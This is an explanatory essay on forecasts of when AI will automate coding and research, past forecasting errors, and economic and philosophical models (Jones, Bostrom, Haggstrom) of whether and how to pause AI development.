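The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses milestones closer to step 2. An AI is an automated coder if a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if a company would rather do research with it alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

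The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the new model put superintelligence in 2034, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave his own forecast as "around 2030". The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April his median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new task set and results for newer models.

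In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in August. Their median dates for the arrival of an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

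They also described a simple calculation behind such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that in August AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He thought this gain doubled every five months and would have to reach 19, or 20 times the unaided speed, for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which he calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, the date would be November 2027. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of METR's range for the tools of 2025, it would be about May 2029. All three inputs are disputed, and two of them depend heavily on staff judging their own speed.

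Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a SAR a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

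They calculated from METR's finding of a doubled pace that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Then they compared several ways of extending the trend.

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
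| Extend the growing speed-up that each point on the ECI brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because, unlike the other rows, it includes further speed-ups as AI takes over more research. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues do not adopt any one of these results as their forecast.

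Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would shift several rows together, and the similarity of the dates is weaker evidence than it seems. The full model also usually requires AI to have matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's failure to get one useful test design from the public models that autumn, or with the agents that gave up on their best ideas in the NeurIPS experiment. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but few people outside the company can check.

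Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A result this surprising may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR had a 60 per cent chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real, and a 10 per cent chance of reporting one by mistake. The report would then raise the chance that the speed-up was real from 4 per cent to only 20 per cent. A reader who never trusted the model would start with a higher estimate than 4 per cent and so end well above 20 per cent. But keeping only the runs that match METR's figure assumes the figure is correct, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3.

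Even sympathetic readers thought the group had overstated its case. On thezvi, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear extreme risks from AI still expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

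### Why the dates differ by decades

| Forecaster and date | Event | Main condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers (SAR) | No deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its software engineers | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
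| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes four tests | None | Median of August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotic assembly | None | Median of October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |
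| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | None stated | 50% by 2098 |

The first row requires AI to do only one kind of work, nearly all of it done on a computer. "Every task" in the AI Impacts survey includes physical work such as wiring a new house, which respondents in 2023 thought AI would be able to do in 17 years. The surveys were also taken at different times. METR's 50 per cent horizon was about 40 minutes when AI Impacts collected its latest answers, and 12 hours or more by the spring of 2026.

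Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it, so specialists in AI timelines may lean towards early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts know more about economics and ordinary workplaces, but few of them see unreleased models in use. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the timelines for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters did.

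Some forecasts concern how widely AI will be used rather than what it will be able to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. He gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge work within ten years after that. A journalist could fairly report his forecast as either the 2030s or the 2040s, depending on which milestone they chose.

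Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 but machines to master every task only in 2042 must think the automated researchers will need 15 years to work out robotics and everything else. That person can't expect the feedback to be strong enough for a powerful intelligence explosion. The gap between a person's dates for a SAR and for HLMI is therefore a rough measure of what they believe about step 3.

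### Predictions that came too early

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but they did not. The same year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which was also wrong. Simon and Allen Newell had earlier forecast that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years of 1957. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so it took four times as long as they had predicted.

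Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. Kurzweil's best-known dates are also in the future. He expects AI to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. But people can now check many of his smaller predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and called 86 per cent of them entirely or essentially correct.

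Independent graders scored Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he did. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009, and they judged a little over 40 per cent true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong organised a second audit, of the same 1999 book's predictions for 2019. The assessors judged about a quarter true or weakly true and about two-thirds false or weakly false. One reason for the gap is that many of the predictions describe something as common or routine, and a generous grader can count them as true if the product merely exists. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers.

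The fall from over 40 per cent to about a quarter suggests that Kurzweil's detailed predictions were less accurate the further ahead he looked. Someone who is wrong about many gadgets can still be right about a general trend. His date of 2029 seemed extreme to most AI researchers in 1999, but it now lies between the two Metaculus medians.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 study of 95 predictions found that over a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever people made them. Their more famous finding, that experts' predictions were no different from other people's, was a mistake. AI Impacts discovered in 2016 that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how people reached their predictions, with relying on an expert's opinion as one of the ways. Sotala agreed that this was probably the case. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, people working specifically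 on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Breezyscroll's report on the 2023 survey, still repeated the original claim.

The correction removes a popular reason for ignoring experts altogether, but it does not show that they predict well. Most of the dates in the collection had not yet passed, so nobody could compare the groups for accuracy.

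### Forecasts that were too slow

More recent forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests. They expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but it was 50.3 per cent. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of whether image recognition could resist deliberate interference.

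The Forecasting Research Institute saw the same pattern in its 2022 tournament. AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

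Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came three years later. Claude did not work alone on it, so it may not be the milestone the researchers imagined, but few of them can have expected anything close to it in 2026. They also thought it would take 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that AI could not yet do this by the summer of 2026, although 19 years now looks too long.

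These errors all concern tests with clear answers, where AI improves fastest. They are good evidence that panels can underestimate how fast test scores will rise, but much weaker evidence that they underestimate how fast AI will change jobs or the economy. Adjusting new forecasts for past errors can also go too far, because forecasters learn. A group that was too cautious in 2022 may have overcompensated by 2026.

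*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative predictions was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later note raised this to about 75 per cent, and in August the group put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The result also depends on the averaging method, since the 65 per cent figure combines predictions by category, whereas the median of the individual predictions was 84 per cent. By their account, most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, though these leave a grader more freedom. Like Kurzweil, they graded their own work, but they concluded that their forecast had been too fast, as their critics had alleged.

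In an exponential trend, a modest shortfall in pace produces a large shortfall in the total gain. If a forecast expects four doublings, or a 16-fold gain, progress at 65 per cent of that pace gives 2.6 doublings, or about a sixfold gain. The dates slip less. In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, these events would happen in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, they would happen in August 2027 and December 2028.

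In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up AI gives to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* can look too slow on this measure even if it was too fast on most others, but the evidence for this measure is harder to check because it depends on METR's reading of documents that Anthropic has largely withheld. The measures on which the scenario was too fast are mostly public, including the length of real tasks that agents complete, where Naam found it wrong by a factor of more than 100.

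### What past false alarms imply

Critics sometimes argue that the failures are enough to dismiss the present warning. Two of President Trump's advisers made this argument after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an article from *MIT Technology Review*, reports that David Sacks called the predictions of doom wrong and that Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. But hardly any prominent forecaster had promised AGI by the summer of 2025. *AI 2027* had set its crisis two years later, and a single model release could not refute it.

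A long run of failed predictions lowers the probability of success in any one year. Researchers have tried to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not managed it in 70 years. From that fact alone, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, gives a chance of 1 in 72 for the next year and about 12 per cent for the next ten. A much higher figure would need specific evidence. However, the rule ignores everything known about today's systems, and a run of failures precedes any invention that people expect too soon. For example, a computer did win at chess, but later than Simon and Newell had predicted.

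The present warning has more evidence behind it than Simon's did. He extrapolated from programs that could prove elementary theorems, and had no measurements of how fast their abilities were growing. Forecasters now have years of test scores and some records of AI doing real AI research. Forecasts based on measurements can still fail, as von Foerster's population formula did, but measurements let people find out sooner. The earlier errors suggest that narrow dates deserve more doubt than the direction of change. They also show that a forecaster's eminence is little protection against error, since Good and Simon were among the best-informed people of their time.

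Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are also harder to test. If AI companies slow down and no SAR appears in 2027, the forecasters can say, perhaps rightly, that their condition was not met. To keep this defence from excusing any outcome, they would have to state beforehand how much of a slowdown would make the forecast no longer apply and which measurements should rise in the meantime. The August update comes closer to this than most warnings do because it gives explicit figures for programmers' speed and a doubling time.

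A missed date would then be informative but not conclusive. A reader might give equal weight to a fast view, which puts the chance of a SAR arriving in 2027 at 70 per cent, and a slow view, which puts it at 5 per cent. If the year passes without one and nobody has slowed down, the reader should lower the weight on the fast view from 50 to 24 per cent.

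## How likely a singularity must be to justify slowing down

A reader who cannot choose between the fast and slow forecasts still has to decide whether to support restraint (step 5). Restraint could be justified even if a singularity is unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The decision also depends on how much good restraint would do and what we would give up for it.

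### The threshold condition

Slowing down is worthwhile if:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance of a near singularity, and d is how much the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe if a singularity came. L is the loss from a catastrophe and C is the cost of the delay, both in years of average consumption per person.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 50 years and C is 0.05 years, or about two and a half weeks of consumption. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent, d is 2 percentage points, and slowing down is worthwhile if p is above 5 per cent. If the delay lowers it only from 10 to 9.8 per cent, p has to be above 50 per cent. The table shows the value that p must exceed in these and other cases.

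| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (d) | C = 0.01 years | C = 0.05 years | C = 0.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 percentage points | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.2 percentage points | 10% | 50% | never worthwhile |

The last column is plausible. A one-year delay would cost 0.5 years of consumption if it left everyone 1 per cent poorer for the next 50 years.

Setting p at 20 per cent or at 60 gives the same answer in seven of the nine cases. Estimates of d and C can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, so they often matter more than p. Vinge's argument against a ban, for example, assumes a high p but a d of about zero, because he expected someone else to develop the technology anyway.

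### Jones on growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his model, AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, or makes consumption infinite at once, but using it carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. He assumes a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because American safety policy implies a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and annual consumption is around $40,000. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

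| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because a year at today's consumption is worth 6 in the model and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would supply part of that extra point anyway. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they are measured in the same unit as the risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and many people might accept a one-in-four chance of death for that.

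Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of a singularity. With γ at 2 and much less discounting, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 per cent if AI only makes people richer, since more is at stake. It rises to 91 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, so his cutoffs don't apply to a temporary delay. He notes that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was best for some settings.

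A second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), assumes that AI will be developed. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output (GDP) per head. Covid-19 killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response.

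In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Giving no weight to future generations, he calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

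The 15.8 per cent looks too high given Jones's own value of life. Over ten years, it adds up to about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with the cost of one year. If the costs of all ten years were counted, the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero, and spending would have to be two or three times as effective to justify any of it. The $100,000 figure is unaffected, but it is a ceiling on what complete protection is worth. The right amount below that ceiling depends on how effective the spending is, which corresponds to d.

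### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts the deaths that AI might prevent and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of extinction was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

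These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When people can wait for safety research to reduce the risk, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
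| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting initially lowers it by about 2.1 percentage points a year. But 2.5 per cent of people die each year, and an immediate launch would have saved four-fifths of them, so these deaths offset about 1.9 points of the annual gain. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for only eight months, when the two rates become equal.

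In this model, the main harm of delay is that the benefits of superintelligence come later. Both that harm and the catastrophe arise only if superintelligence would otherwise have come, so p appears on both sides of the threshold condition and cancels out. The decision then depends on how the safety gained compares with the lives lost by waiting. Two people who share Bostrom's assumptions could put p at 5 and 95 per cent and still agree on whether to wait.

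Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

The argument depends heavily on counting only living people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations and the wishes of living people who care about them. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

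Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong added that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude, could be worse than death, and that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom answered that his perspective may be part of a fuller view, and that he doesn't claim it is the correct one. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. His model is good evidence that delay can be harmful even when the risk is high, but it gives little guidance to people who also care about their descendants.

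### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths soon after its launch, a year's delay would itself be a disaster. But a slowdown would do less harm if the cures would take years to arrive anyway. New treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Doctors and scientists could also still use existing models under a limit on training more powerful ones.

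Slowing down would harm some people more than others. Old and sick people have less time to wait for a safer launch, and Jones's model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones because extra consumption is worth more to them. A slowdown that is good for a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country may be bad for someone with a fatal disease.

### Rivals who do not slow down

If one developer slows down and the others carry on, the delay may not improve safety. It could make catastrophe more likely if the new leader is less careful, in which case d is negative. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if rivals join in and raises it by 1 point if they don't. With a 60 per cent chance that they join, d averages 0.8 points, and the threshold for p in the original example rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance, d is negative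 on average, and no value of p would justify slowing down.

Bostrom compares three ways to pause. A leading company can use its lead for extra safety work. This needs no regulator, but it ends when a rival catches up, and present leads are a few months at most. A government can impose a moratorium, which may last longer but could push the work abroad or into military programmes. An international ban would cover more developers, but it needs strict enforcement to stop the least cooperative states from carrying on in secret, and a ban enforced that strictly might become permanent. He also describes a more limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

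The race objection is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one company or country, but a weaker one against preparing a joint pause. Rivals have some reason to cooperate, because an AI takeover would harm all of them, but they may not want the same amount of caution. Binder (2021) calculates in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who value only their own survival should accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques could then tempt a selfish developer to launch sooner rather than more safely.

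### Very small probabilities

A large enough L makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies at least ten quadrillion future people. But the same reasoning could also be used to reject the precaution, because it always has some tiny chance of causing a catastrophe itself, for example by starting a war over an AI treaty.

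Caution can be justified without such numbers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of the distant future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If p is 10 per cent and d is 0.2 percentage points, a delay lowers each person's risk of death by 0.02 percentage points, assuming the catastrophe kills everyone. At $10 million a life, that is worth $2,000 per person. This would pay for a lot of inspection, but not for a delay that cost half a year's consumption.

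### No plan for the time gained

A delay reduces risk only if people use it well. In Bostrom's model, if safety research lowers a 20 per cent risk by 1 per cent a year, waiting is not worthwhile. A pause could also make matters worse if chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained larger models, because AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. And if people saw an early pause as pointless, they might refuse a later one that would do more good.

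Supporters of a slowdown can answer that governments could also use the time to write emergency plans and learn how to verify an agreement. AI agents could help with safety research too, but their success on known faults depended on having a quick and reliable way to score results, and nobody has shown that extra months would solve the problems that lack one. A proposal to slow down is much more convincing if it specifies what work must be finished and how people will know when it is done.

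### Pausing now or when the evidence calls for it

Governments could instead set up a warning system and pause only if it raised an alarm. Suppose p is 20 per cent, L is 50 years, d is 2 percentage points and a pause costs 0.5 years of consumption. An immediate pause would gain 0.2 years on average, less than it costs. Suppose also that a warning system costs 0.01 years, detects 80 per cent of approaching singularities and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where none is approaching. The chance of a pause would then be 24 per cent, so the policy would cost 0.13 years on average and gain 0.16. If the system detected only half of approaching singularities, the cost and gain would be equal.

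This calculation assumes that a late pause works as well as an early one. Bostrom thinks a late pause would work better, because researchers could study the actual system, while Chan and colleagues fear that it could come too late. The choice between an immediate pause and a conditional one depends on this disagreement at least as much as on p.

Mandatory reports from AI companies on how much of their research they have automated could provide the information a warning system needs. Supporting such reports requires believing only that automation might become dangerous and that people could learn something about it from the figures. If reporting cost 0.0005 years of consumption, or about four hours' worth, and lowered the chance of catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points, it would be worthwhile at any p above 5 per cent. Companies would have to use common definitions, since Anthropic and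 OpenAI now publish different measures.

Resident evaluators could check these reports, but anyone who supports using them must also believe that outsiders can interpret a company's data and will be free to say what they find. METR's work at Anthropic gives some evidence that outsiders can interpret the data, and Anthropic's redactions show why the freedom to report matters. Evaluators who could not publish their evidence would need the right to show it to a regulator.

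Supporting an agreed threshold requires more assumptions, namely that someone can measure the danger before it is too late and that developers will really stop. Anthropic's own threshold shows both difficulties. Nobody could tell exactly when the company crossed it, and Anthropic did not say what would follow. A useful agreement would set the threshold low enough to allow for measurement error and specify the response in advance. Bostrom models a similar policy, in which developers keep testing and launch only when the results are good enough. His simulated tests can identify a terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

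Supporting an immediate pause requires the strongest beliefs. Supporters must think that enough rivals would join, that researchers can use the time before more powerful systems exist, and that waiting for clearer evidence would leave too little time to act, though they need not think a singularity probable. Christiano's proposal to slow down now and prepare for a later stop lies between an immediate pause and waiting for an alarm. Someone who doubts that companies would obey an alarm has a reason to prefer an early pause even at a fairly low p, while someone who expects the alarm to work and a late pause to achieve more could put p at 50 per cent and still want to wait.
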